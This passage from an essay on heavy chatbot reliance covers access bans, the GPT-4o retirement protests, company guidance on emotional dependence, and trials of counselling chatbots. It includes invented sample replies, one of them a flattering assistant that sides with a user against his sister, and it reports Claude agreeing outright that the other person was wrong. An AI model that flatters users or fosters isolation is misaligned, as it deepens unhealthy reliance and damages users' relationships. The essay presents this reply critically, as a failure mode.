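This is a reason to depart from CRAFT, in which Meyers and colleagues let some relatives change their behaviour without telling the drinker why. If a relative were warm on some evenings and absent on others without explanation, and the user described the pattern to a chatbot, "she's trying to control you" would be a reasonable guess. That accusation would be less plausible if she had already told him what she was doing and why.

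## What happens when access is limited or removed

The clerk is an adult, so his sister can't take his chatbot away and has to appeal to what he wants. Parents, however, can confiscate a phone, governments can restrict access by law, and a company can shut a product down overnight. The person may still want to use the chatbot after any of these. They might go without it, find something similar, or keep using it in secret.

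### Who sets the limit

A person may set a limit on their own chatbot use or agree on one with someone else. A parent or government may impose a limit, or a company may end access by withdrawing a product.

| Who sets the limit | Why the person keeps to it | What may replace the chatbot | What the person may hide |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user alone | They want to | Whatever they planned, or nothing | Little, unless they told somebody and then slipped |
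| The user and someone else | They had a say and gave their word | Something the two arranged, such as a shared dinner | Slips, if admitting them would disappoint the other person |
| A parent or the state | They have to | Anything the rule doesn't cover | Continued use, from whoever enforces the rule |
| The company | They have no choice | A rival product, or nothing | Little, if the product has gone for everyone |

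These are predictions, since nobody has compared all four among chatbot users. They fit Wang's argument in *Developing Digital Self-Regulation in Adolescence* (2026) that outside control may reduce how much teenagers use a technology for a while but does less to teach them to manage it. Wang thinks teenagers are more likely to adopt a parent's rule as their own when adults explain it and take the teenager's view seriously. This is a theoretical model in which such a change is possible but not certain.

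Limits that people set for themselves have the best motive but the weakest enforcement. If a student decides to stop chatting at midnight, nobody else will know when she doesn't. Many of the users Shen and colleagues studied had tried willpower and gone back. When people agree on a limit with someone else, that person may notice if they break it. A limit imposed by others can work on people who don't want to change, but it is the most likely to provoke reactance.

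### Parents' rules and teenagers' symptoms

Teenagers with more social media problems tend to report fewer rules at home. Rules may protect them, or parents may give up on rules once the problems start. Geurts, Vossen and colleagues (2024), in *Bidirectional Within-Family Effects of Restrictive Mediation Practices*, tried to find out which comes first. In early 2016 they surveyed 1,928 Dutch pupils, aged 13 on average, and they surveyed them again in 2017 and 2018.

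The pupils reported on rules set in advance, such as whether they could take a phone to bed on a school night, and on restrictions imposed in reaction, such as a parent telling them to switch off now or giving them five more minutes. They also said which of nine symptoms of problematic use they had experienced in the past year, such as being unable to think of anything else.

Families differ in many ways that affect both rules and symptoms. A strict father may also be calm, and his daughter may do well because he is calm. Geurts and colleagues therefore used a model that sets aside each family's usual level of strictness. They tested whether a daughter had fewer symptoms than expected after a year in which her father was stricter than usual. They also tested the reverse, whether a father changed what he did after a year in which his daughter had more symptoms.

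| What rose in one year | What happened a year later | Standardised effect |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Fewer rules set in advance | −0.25 to −0.26 |
| Symptoms | More restrictions in reaction | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Rules set in advance | No clear change in symptoms | 0.07 to 0.08 |
| Restrictions in reaction | No clear change in symptoms | −0.04 |

The effects ran from the teenager to the parents. When symptoms rose, parents apparently stopped setting rules and intervened more in the moment. Geurts and colleagues suggest that parents lose faith in rules that don't seem to work, and cite research in which parents became less strict once their children started drinking. Alternatively, teenagers who can't put their phones down may notice every interruption and report more of them, even if their parents interrupt no more than before.

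The researchers had expected reactive restrictions to worsen symptoms by provoking reactance, but found no sign of this. A mother who shouts "off, now" at her son every night at eleven probably isn't making him more dependent, but she has little reason to expect him to be less dependent next year.

The lack of a clear change does not prove that there was no effect. Given the margins of error, a large benefit from rules a year later is unlikely, but a fairly large one from reactive restrictions remains possible. A yearly survey also could not detect an effect that lasted a week. The typical pupil had only about one symptom, and only 712 pupils took part in the third year, mostly because whole classes and schools dropped out.

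The model also separated out differences between families less cleanly for symptoms than for rules. It detected no stable differences between pupils in symptoms, so it used the average of the whole sample as everyone's usual level. "More symptoms than usual" therefore meant more than the average pupil had, and some differences between families may have remained in the results.

The study provides little evidence about concealment. Deception is only one of the nine symptoms, so a total score could stay level while a teenager lied more and argued less. It also doesn't show that rules are useless at every age. Research on alcohol found that strict rules mainly protected adolescents who hadn't started drinking, and Geurts and colleagues think early rules about social media might work the same way. If that were also true of chatbots, a rule would have more effect on a ten-year-old who has never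 had a chatbot companion than on a fifteen-year-old who talks to one every night.

### China's limits on playing time

Governments can enforce a limit that no single family could. From 1 November 2019, China required online game companies to limit under-18s to 90 minutes of play a day, or three hours on public holidays, and to block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, checked whether heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day, six days a week, fell after the rules. They used records from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play on about 2.4 billion accounts, over the 11 weeks before the rules and the 11 weeks after.

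Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% of accounts in an average week to 0.88%, making accounts 1.14 times as likely to play heavily. The researchers had decided before obtaining the data that only a ratio of 2.0 would matter in practice, so they don't count this as a meaningful increase. They also don't think the rules backfired, because heavy play rose more over the same weeks in countries including Belgium, Poland and Sweden. In September 2021, China cut the allowance to one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays, and the researchers found no fall after that either.

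The records don't include players' ages, which is a serious problem for a study of a rule about minors. Heavy play among teenagers could have fallen while heavy play among adults rose. Zendle and colleagues acknowledge this but still think the most likely explanation is that the policy was ineffective.

A rough calculation suggests that they should be less confident. Tencent, China's largest game company, reported that minors accounted for 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. Suppose they had also made up 6.4% of heavy players in the Unity data before the rules. If every one of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. That is far less than the halving that would match a threshold of 2.0, and ordinary weekly swings could easily hide it. Tencent's figure comes from after the rules began, so the share may have been higher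 before, but minors would have had to make up around half of heavy players for the study to detect a change even if all of them had stopped playing heavily.

The data also track accounts rather than people. There are more accounts than people in China, so some players must have had several, and several people may have shared one. Most of the games came from small developers. If large companies enforced the rules and small ones didn't, teenagers may have moved to the small developers' games, and Unity's records would include their arrival but not their departure from the games they left. Zendle and colleagues consider both this switching and evasion of the rules plausible, but their data can't establish either. They looked for a wave of new accounts and found that people created slightly fewer after the rules than before.

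China has since applied the same approach to chatbots. A central government policy that took effect in July 2026 banned AI services "that lead to emotional dependence". According to Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026), some users say the ban has left them with an "emotional void". Gamers who lose one game can usually find a similar one, but someone who loses an AI companion may not see another as a replacement.

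### The Character.AI ban

On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat with its characters by 25 November. The company cited questions from regulators and was also facing several lawsuits over harm to young users. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the company first capped under-18s at two hours of chat a day and planned to lower the cap over the following weeks. They could still use the characters to make videos, stories and streams.

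The company's ban applied only to minors, so teenagers who wanted to stay had a reason to hide their age. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young people's use of the platform, describes the platform's enforcement of age limits as weak and says that, anecdotally, some minors still got in, but nobody outside the company knows how many.

The best evidence on how teenagers felt about such restrictions comes from *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), which analysed 3,930 Reddit posts about chatbot companions that an AI model had judged likely to come from someone aged 13 to 17. The researchers paraphrased quotations to protect the posters.

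Some posters described an age limit as the loss of something that had helped them. One could no longer use the app to manage their mental health because they were still a minor. Others objected that the companies treated sexual content as the only issue, when many teenagers came for comfort or creativity. They didn't want unrestricted access, and one suggested sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. Another poster left a platform because it asked for a face scan to verify their age. Such checks can drive away people of any age who object to them.

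The strongest reactions were to interruptions and changes that had nothing to do with age. One poster had a panic attack after waking to find the site unavailable, and another said a character was dead after an update changed its personality. Some copied old conversations and tried to continue with the same characters elsewhere, and one built a replacement for the whole platform. But one user thought a character recreated on another service wouldn't feel like the same companion.

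None of the accounts that Namvarpour and colleagues quote about age restrictions describes relief. Yet some posters disliked what their use was doing to them. One kept choosing the chatbot over revising for exams, and another felt they had turned against the person they wanted to be. Some teenagers in that position probably welcomed a ban that made the decision for them, but someone who felt better without the app would have less reason to post about it. The study can't show how common either reaction was, because the posters chose to write and nobody verified their ages.

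### The removal of GPT-4o

Adults went through something similar in August 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested on the social network X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company brought the model back for paying customers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good in February 2026.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion, about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. One user wrote, "I wish I got a chance to say goodbye." For others, it was more like losing a business partner, because they had spent months learning how to get good work out of the model.

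Lai also searched the posts for wording about lost choice and found that only 72, about 5%, said explicitly that OpenAI had taken a choice away. This is a minimum, because the search covered only set phrases. Of the 72 posts, 31 used coercive terms such as "forced". Among those 31, 52% also mentioned users' rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with about 15% of the rest. They were no more likely than other posts to express grief or betrayal.

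The loss itself and the way OpenAI imposed it may therefore have upset people in different ways. A company that gave users more say might face less anger about their rights but just as much grief. However, the 52% figure represents only 16 of 31 posts, and people who write "forced" may just tend to write "consent" too. The 1,482 posts also came from only 381 accounts, so a few persistent protesters could have shaped the result.

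*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covers the same movement on a larger scale, with 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. About 22,900 of the posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing changes to it. A post could count towards two categories.

| Reason given | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
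| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equal replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personal help and a shared history of work | 11% |

People who wanted the model back were thus asking for different things, and a substitute that provided one could fail to provide another. For example, a faster model would not comfort someone who misses a confidant. This sorting is provisional because an AI model, GPT-4o mini, did it, and Wu has so far checked only the reasons, on a sample of 200 posts, with moderate agreement between one human and several models.

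Among the protest posts that made a specific demand, about 13% objected to stigma, including portrayals of GPT-4o's users as addicted or delusional. People raise the same objection in family arguments. OpenAI had presented a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" as one of GPT-5's improvements. Reducing reliance may have been a good reason for the change, but a user who felt that the company had taken away a friend could hear it as an insult.

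Alternatives to GPT-4o were the main subject of only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify, and Lai likewise found few stories of people switching. Lai's explanation draws on an earlier study by Jaime Banks of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Users who thought of their companion as portable tried to recreate it elsewhere, while those who thought it existed only in that app mourned it. Many GPT-4o users seem to have thought of their companions as tied to the model. One said of a companion named Rui that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui." But people who had happily switched to another chatbot would have had little reason to keep posting #Keep4o, so these figures almost certainly understate how many people switched.

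### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this by giving GPT-4o and two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, the same 14 scripted conversations. A clinical psychologist wrote the conversations, which included loneliness, grief, panic and attempts at romance. Each model went through every conversation five times, and an automated judge scored all 2,100 replies from 1 to 10.

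| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance. The newer models were better at recognising that someone was in danger and somewhat worse at holding back advice that should come from a professional. Early in a conversation with a distressed 17-year-old, for example, GPT-4o's average score for recognising danger fell to 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never went below 7.8 in the same conversation. So a user who fought to keep GPT-4o because they felt it understood them may have been defending the model more likely to miss a crisis.

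The test doesn't show that the protesters imagined the change. All three models scored close to the top of the scale for empathy, which left little room to detect differences. The judge was the researchers' own commercial product, and no human clinician checked its scores. GPT-5-mini is also a smaller model than the GPT-5 that many ChatGPT users encountered in August 2025.

More importantly, the models were tested in scripted conversations of ten turns, without the shared jokes, pet names and familiarity that build up over months. A patient can badly miss a former therapist even if the replacement is just as kind. Keeman and Keeman offer another explanation, that GPT-4o's quality varied more and people remembered its occasional brilliant replies. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and nobody campaigned for it. They attribute that to how few people used it for conversation, which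 is possible but untested.

### Sudden and gradual withdrawal

Eleven days before the Character.AI ban took full effect, Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned that teenagers who lost a companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm or suicide. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, Halpern supported the ban but said parents often don't realise that a child may feel as if a best friend or boyfriend has just died. Halpern said parents should watch for changes in the weeks afterwards, and asked California's health department to issue a public warning.

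KQED reported on a 14-year-old boy in Florida who had fallen in love with a chatbot. He became despondent after his mother took his phone away because of trouble at school. After his death, she came to see his state as a mixture of withdrawal and grief. Her account is a reason to take a child's distress seriously when they lose access to a chatbot, but it can't show what caused his death. The same is true of the other cases behind the lawsuits.

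Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses technology for children, thought Character.AI's time limits were better than cutting off access at once, but he wanted a slower phase-out and more help reaching clinicians. Character.AI said it had consulted experts in teenage safety, announced the change widely and given users lists of mental health resources.

The two-hour cap was most abrupt for the heaviest users, and for lighter users it was hardly a taper at all. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* mentions reports of teenagers using the platform for up to seven hours a day. A girl who did so would have lost five of those hours, or 71%, on the first day. A boy who chatted for forty minutes before bed would have noticed nothing until the cap fell below forty minutes, perhaps only days before the end.

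A taper could instead start from each person's own use. If the company had halved everyone's time each week, the girl would have gone from seven hours a day to three and a half, then to an hour and three quarters, and would have reached about 26 minutes after four weeks, almost exactly the 27 days between the announcement and the ban. This taper would still have accounted only for how long people used the chatbot, not why, and the boy might use his forty minutes to get to sleep.

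Whether tapering helps depends on whether heavy chatbot use is an addiction, which is disputed. Doctors taper some drugs because the body has adapted to them and reacts dangerously when they are stopped suddenly. Nobody has shown that anything similar happens with chatbots. If losing a companion is more like a bereavement, cutting use from seven hours to two may just spread the loss over a month. It would then help to have time to say goodbye, a copy of the conversations, and somebody else to talk to at the hour when the chatbot used to answer. Character.AI's videos and stories kept teenagers on the platform, but they do little for someone who wants to be asked about their day.

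OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o twice, first without warning and then, when it retired the model, with about two weeks' notice. Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement, so notice didn't prevent protest. But this isn't a fair test of notice, because by February 2026 the movement had had six months to organise, its members had already won once, and this time the loss was permanent. Posts also measure how loudly people objected, which may have little to do with other effects, such as how well they slept.

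Companies retire models regularly, so they could study how losing one affects users. A company planning to close a model in two months could tell a random half of consenting adult users now and the other half six weeks later. It could ask both groups about their mood, their sleep and whom they talk to, before the closure and for some months after. Everyone would lose the model on the same day, so only the length of notice would differ, although news of the closure would probably leak from one group to the other. The company could also offer some of these users help finding other support and compare them with the rest. Anyone at risk would need care whichever group they were in.

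Ending access gradually also requires a company that has the money to do it. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026, after lawsuits over the deaths of minors and trouble earning enough money. An adult who relies on a companion from a failing company could lose it with little notice, even if nobody has objected to it. A relative can raise that possibility without criticising anyone by asking, "What would you do in the evenings if it shut down?" This is a fair question about any small company's product, and the answer may be the start of a plan.

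## What an assistant can say to a user who relies on it heavily

A relative has to find a good moment to ask what someone would do without their chatbot. The assistant is already talking with the user, often when nobody else is awake, and the user may have told it things the family doesn't know. Unlike a relative, it can't take away the user's phone or stop cooking their dinner. It can only choose what to say, and the company that trains it decides much of that in advance.

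Nobody seems to have compared accusing and curious replies to heavy chatbot users. The evidence consists of company guidance, grades for sample replies, a benchmark of counselling skill, and a few trials of chatbots for gamblers.

### Three replies to one message

Suppose a man in his twenties tells a chatbot, "I talk to you more than anyone. My sister says it's sick, so I've stopped telling her." He relies on the chatbot heavily, but he hasn't mentioned losing sleep, work or friends, so the assistant can't tell whether this is over-reliance. The replies below are invented, and his answers are guesses based on how drinkers respond to counsellors.

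A *confronting* assistant might write, "Your sister is right. You've become dependent on me, and hiding it proves it. You need to cut down and tell her the truth." The user has now heard the same accusation twice, and he will probably defend himself: "You don't know what she's like. At least you used to listen." If the assistant calls that an excuse, it repeats the argument he had with his sister, but he can end this one by closing the app. He can then open a rival chatbot, or start a new conversation and not mention his sister. The assistant may also be wrong, since two sentences from him are weak evidence of dependence. If he already half agreed with his sister, he might be relieved to hear it said plainly, but the assistant has no way of knowing whether he did.

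A flattering assistant might write, "I'm so glad you come to me. What we have is special, and your sister just doesn't understand it. You don't owe her an explanation." This will feel much better to him. He may add that his sister has always been jealous of anything he enjoys, and an assistant that keeps flattering him will agree that she sounds controlling. Within two messages, it has judged a woman it knows only from his complaints and given him a reason not to answer the next time she asks how he is. Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave warns against taking a one-sided story at face value, because doing so can create or widen a rift. The company found conversations in which Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong.

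An assistant using *motivational interviewing* might write to a user whose sister has criticized his chatbot habit, "You talk here more than anywhere else, and it sounds as if your sister's comment stung. You used to tell her about it. What were those conversations like?" The first sentence is a reflection that doesn't judge whether his habit is sick or fine. The second returns to something he mentioned in passing, that he has stopped telling her. The question leaves him free to say that he misses those talks or that he is glad they ended.

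If he writes, "Good, actually. We used to talk most days," that is close to change talk, although it is more about his sister than the chatbot. The assistant can reflect that he misses her and ask whether he would like help writing her a message. If he doesn't want to discuss the chatbot with her, the message can be about her new job. Once he has sent it, the assistant says good night and asks nothing further.

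He might instead write, "Awful. She's criticised me my whole life." The assistant shouldn't press him to ring her, because it doesn't know whether she is good for him. It can ask who else he talks to, or what he would do on an evening when the chatbot was down. If he answers "nobody" and "I'd go mad", that is serious, and the assistant can ask whether he would like to hear why it might be a problem, then explain if he says yes. Without that step, MI becomes the vague kindness that Torous noticed in clinicians, and the man could spend months feeling understood while nothing else in his life changed.

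### What OpenAI changed in October 2025

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to handle messages like this one. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an update to the default model that covered psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. To distinguish emotional reliance from healthy engagement, OpenAI looks for signs that someone has become attached to the model alone and that their relationships, health or duties are suffering as a result. The man's message is a borderline case. He has pulled away from his sister, but perhaps because of what she said rather than because the chatbot replaced her.

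In this work, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages show signs of emotional reliance. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) put the number of weekly users at about 800 million at the time, which would make this group about 1.2 million people. The two percentages suggest that most of what these users write looks ordinary. If they sent as many messages as the average user, about one in five of their messages would show these signs. They probably send more, so the true share is likely lower.

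Small detection errors can distort the estimate because the behaviour is so rare. In a hypothetical group of a million users, 1,000 are over-attached. A detector that finds 800 of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the rest would flag about 1,800 people, more than half of them by mistake. The company would then report 0.18% when the true rate was 0.1%. OpenAI acknowledges the problem and says that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

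OpenAI trained the model to encourage connection with other people when a conversation shows emotional reliance. In its sample exchange, a user says they like talking to AIs more than to real people. ChatGPT thanks the user, says that it is there to add to what people give them, not to replace it, and adds that real people can surprise and challenge them. It then asks what makes these conversations feel easier.

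That is much closer to the MI reply than to the other two, but it makes an unrequested correction before asking the question, whereas an MI counsellor would normally listen first. The question also invites the user to list what is good about the chatbot, which is sustain talk. It is still worth asking, because the answer may reveal what the chatbot provides that people don't. For example, a user who says "you never sigh at me" is also telling the assistant how people at home respond to them.

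OpenAI graded the new replies in three ways, with different points of comparison.

| How OpenAI graded replies | Compared with | Result for emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates from real conversations | GPT-5 as released in August 2025 | About 80% fewer replies that fell short |
| Clinicians' ratings of 507 replies to difficult messages | GPT-4o | 42% fewer undesired replies |
| Automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult conversations | The previous GPT-5 | 97% met the standard, up from 50% |

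The gains look large, and all three methods found an improvement. But the 42% is a relative reduction. Undesired replies might have fallen from 50% to 29%, or from 10% to about 6%, and OpenAI doesn't say which. The automated result depends on OpenAI's own written guides to good and bad replies, which it used both to teach the model and to track its performance, so a score of 97% mainly shows that the model has learned the guides.

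Clinicians helped with the guide, but they don't fully agree on what a good reply is. More than 170 of them took part in the wider project, some writing ideal replies and others rating the model's. Across the three areas, two clinicians judging the same reply agreed 71% to 77% of the time. If each had approved 70% of replies at random, they would have agreed 58% of the time. So the clinicians do share a standard, but it is loose, and perhaps a quarter of replies could pass or fail depending on who reads them.

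None of these grades measures what users did next. The man might not write to his sister even after a perfect reply, and a clumsy one could still lead him to ring her. To find out whether the change helped, OpenAI would have to ask users some weeks later how they were sleeping and whom they had seen. The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues did ask people about their social lives, but it came before this update and didn't compare ways of responding to reliance.

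### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, tells the model to give users as much freedom as is safe. OpenAI keeps most instructions easy to override to avoid being paternalistic. The October 2025 edition also makes explicit that the model should support and respect users' relationships with other people. OpenAI admits that its released models don't yet fully follow the document.

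*Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, a post from inside OpenAI, sets out the aim of making ChatGPT warm and helpful by default "without seeking to form emotional bonds with the user". The model shouldn't have an invented past, romantic interests or a fear of death, since these would invite unhealthy dependence. The line "what we have is special" in the flattering reply breaks this rule.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic wrote mainly for the model itself, accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. The document calls flattery, fostering isolation and enabling unhealthy patterns corrosive, and it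 calls moralising disrespectful, so both a flattering reply and a confronting one would fail by its standard.

The two companies want much the same reply to the man's message, but they differ more over which users should cause concern. A woman whose chatbot use hasn't harmed her friendships, sleep or work might still wish she could make small decisions without it. She falls outside OpenAI's definition of emotional reliance but meets Anthropic's test for concern, because she doesn't endorse her own habit. A man who has dropped all his friends and says he is happier clearly meets OpenAI's definition. Under Anthropic's test, Claude would have to judge whether he would still say so after thinking it over, and it could get that wrong because it sees only his side. But Claude may also act when it can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in his interest, which narrows the difference between the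 two companies.

They also differ in how much they rely on rules. OpenAI wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgement. They fear, for example, that training Claude always to recommend professional help when emotions come up would teach it to protect itself before the person it is talking to. Rules have the advantage that outsiders can check them. OpenAI could publish a compliance rate for emotional reliance partly because it had written down what compliance meant. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* reports tests on suicide and self-harm and on sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A sycophancy test might catch the flattering reply, but it wouldn't show how Claude handles dependence in general.

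Anthropic's approach may not always have been this relaxed. *AI craziness mitigation efforts*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a stricter instruction that Claude should be especially careful "to not allow the user to develop emotional attachment" to it. One reader objected that this instruction would be hardest on people with no other relationships. The objection is fair. An assistant can refuse to pretend that it loves a user, but it can't control whether the user becomes attached, and turning cold to prevent attachment would hurt lonely users most.

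Anthropic found that Claude resisted a user's request in fewer than 10% of coaching and counselling conversations, usually for safety reasons, such as when a user asked for dangerous weight-loss advice. Confrontation is therefore rare, but we can't tell from this figure what Claude does instead, because a patient counsellor and a flatterer would both have a low rate of resistance.

All this guidance leaves a gap for companion chatbots. OpenAI and Anthropic let other companies build products on their models and change much of the default behaviour, within limits. Anthropic allows these companies to give Claude a persona, or to tell it not to discuss emotionally difficult topics at all. Users of such products may therefore get a much warmer or much colder assistant than the one in OpenAI's or Anthropic's own app.

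### How well language models do motivational interviewing

A model has to be able to do what the guidance asks. Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models*, tested ten models at an addiction clinic in Bengaluru, India. They used 96 written practice conversations about alcohol or tobacco and transcripts of 34 real sessions with patients. A model wrote its own reply at each of the counsellor's turns, but the client's next line stayed as it was in the transcript.

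An addiction psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist scored the replies without being told who had written them. They used a standard scale for grading the counsellor's side of a motivational interviewing (MI) session. It counts, for example, how many reflections are *complex*, meaning they add something the client hasn't quite said. Nearly all the models reached at least a fair standard on every main measure, and none confronted clients or otherwise broke with the method. The three best models went on to the real sessions.

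| Measure in the real sessions | Standard for "good" | Psychiatrist | Three best models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex reflections, as a share of reflections | 50% | 39% | 96% |
| Reflections for each question | 2 | 1.2 | More than 2.8 |
| Typical length of a reply | None | 7 words | 27 to 46 words |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first in 26 of the 34 sessions and the psychiatrist in seven. But the psychiatrist was talking to a patient in real time, while the models worked from a detailed prompt that the researchers had refined to bring out good MI. In the practice conversations, a psychiatrist who could take time over each line was much more competitive and used the most techniques that MI recommends, such as affirming the client. However, one of the two raters, Jha, had written those human replies and might have recognised them even without names attached.

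Two other psychiatrists tried to tell the human replies from the machine ones in the practice set and were right 56% of the time. Jha and colleagues had told them to expect a model in two thirds of the transcripts, so they would have scored 67% by answering "AI" every time. The psychiatrists could barely tell the replies apart, at least when the human had carefully scripted the lines too.

Much better models now exist, so a lack of skill at writing motivational interviewing (MI) replies is unlikely to be the obstacle. The test can't show whether the replies work, because the clients' lines were fixed. Real clients would sometimes answer "No, that's not what I meant" to a model that offers a complex reflection nearly every time. Long replies may also discourage clients from doing the talking, as MI requires, because someone who gets 45 thoughtful words each time, rather than a counsellor's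 seven, may just read them.

Some evidence suggests that clients do respond. *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025) reports that an earlier, partly scripted chatbot called MIBot significantly changed smokers' readiness to quit. Readiness is not the same as quitting, though, and the trials with drinkers showed that what people say can be a poor predictor of what they do.

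### Trials of chatbots for gamblers

Studies of chatbots that try to reduce gambling are the nearest tests of whether a machine can talk someone out of a habit. *Unguided Chatbot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioural Intervention for Problem Gamblers Through Messaging App* (So, Furukawa and colleagues, 2020) describes a study that recruited 253 people in Japan through advertisements shown to those searching online for ways to stop gambling. The main analysis covers 197 of them, because it excludes 56 who took part while the server was down. Family or friends had already criticised nearly two thirds of the 197 for gambling, and none of them was seeing a professional about it.

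Half the participants got daily messages for 28 days from GAMBOT, a chatbot on the messaging app LINE. The chatbot followed a fixed script drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy, asked about urges to gamble and taught ways to resist them. The other half only filled in questionnaires. On the main measure of gambling problems, the chatbot group did 1.14 points better on a 27-point scale, a gap that could easily be due to chance. On a second scale, which asked about the past week, the chatbot group did about three points better, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers had forgotten to collect that second score at the start, so they couldn't adjust for any initial difference between the groups.

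Of the 96 people in the GAMBOT group, 74 were still taking part at the end, which is good for an online programme with no therapist. A follow-up trial with 139 people, *Guided versus unguided chatbot-delivered cognitive behavioral intervention* (2024), added personal messages from a therapist for half of them. Symptoms fell a lot in both groups over 12 weeks, by 10.2 points with the therapist and 11.7 without, so the messages apparently added nothing. Everyone had the chatbot, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from it.

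In *Evaluating the Efficacy of Electronic Screening, Brief Intervention, and Referral to Treatment*, Wright, Quigley and Dymond (2026) gave 83 British gamblers either an online programme based on motivational interviewing or a comparison activity. The programme wasn't a chatbot. Both groups improved over 12 weeks, with no significant difference between them. Gamblers who volunteer for a study may be at a low point, and many would have improved without any help.

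Weragoda's *Gabi* describes a small Australian pilot of a chatbot, also called Gabi, that was built on a language model. A therapist read the conversations each weekday. Gabi was meant to lead people to human help, but only two of the 31 people who signed up accepted a referral to a gambling therapist. One finished the therapy, and the other decided against it and went back to the chatbot. The rest turned down offers of a human therapist or a helpline and carried on with Gabi's educational material. The pilot wasn't designed to test whether Gabi worked.

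That may not matter much for gamblers, since time with Gabi keeps them away from the slot machines. It matters a great deal for someone who relies heavily on a chatbot, because talking to a chatbot about the habit adds to their chatbot use.

### When the assistant refuses to continue

An assistant could avoid this problem by declining to talk, but Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that an abrupt refusal does harm of its own. Safety systems already cut some conversations short, usually when a user mentions suicide or self-harm, and give a helpline number instead of a reply. The user has just told something painful to a chatbot that had been responding warmly, and Ni and Yang expect them to feel rejected or ashamed, and to be slower to ask anyone for help next time.

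This is a conceptual proposal, as Ni and Yang say. They draw on what therapists know about ending treatment suddenly, and on accounts from users. One person on the Chinese social network RedNote described feeling "100% unconditional empathy" from a chatbot until a safety warning interrupted, then feeling isolated and helpless. Others said they had to fight the AI to get any empathy. These accounts show that some people feel hurt, but not how many, how long it lasts, or whether anyone comes to more harm than they would have if the chatbot had continued. The accounts probably also underrepresent people who called the helpline number they were given, since they would have had less reason to post.

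Ajmani and colleagues collected written accounts from 53 Americans who had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis. Many had no access to a professional, or were afraid of stigma or of burdening someone. A referral alone sends them back to the people they were avoiding, with the same fears. The 16 mental health experts in the study thought human connection was essential in a crisis, and Ajmani and colleagues conclude that an assistant should make the person more ready to contact someone. For example, the assistant could help them work out what to say.

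Ni and Yang's alternative to a sudden stop has several stages. The assistant explains its limits early, before anything goes wrong. If a risky subject comes up, it slows down, acknowledges the distress and says in plain words that a safety rule applies. It then offers two to four options, such as a calming exercise, a message to a friend or a call to a helpline, and makes clear that the limit comes from its design and isn't the user's fault. Nobody has tested the sequence. (In an emergency, there is also the question of how often to repeat a referral that someone has already turned down.)

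The man with the disapproving sister isn't in crisis, but an assistant might still refuse to talk about his situation if the product's owner had banned emotional topics. If it said "I can't discuss that," he would be rebuffed a second time for the same admission. It could instead say, "This app isn't set up for personal subjects, and that's no reflection on you. Is there someone you'd like to message about it?" This reply sets the same limit but encourages him to turn to someone he can talk to.

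The last stage of Ni and Yang's sequence is less suitable for a user who already talks to the chatbot more than to anyone else. In this stage, the assistant praises the user's progress and says that when they come back, they can keep building on what is working. That may comfort someone who fears abandonment, but it invites a heavily reliant user to return.

### Does warmth prolong the use?

A sceptic could also object that motivational interviewing gives users reasons to keep coming back, because a chatbot that uses it is patient, never tires, and makes them feel understood. When a chatbot listens well to someone who relies on chatbots, it provides what the person comes for, whereas a counsellor who listens well to a drinker doesn't provide alcohol.

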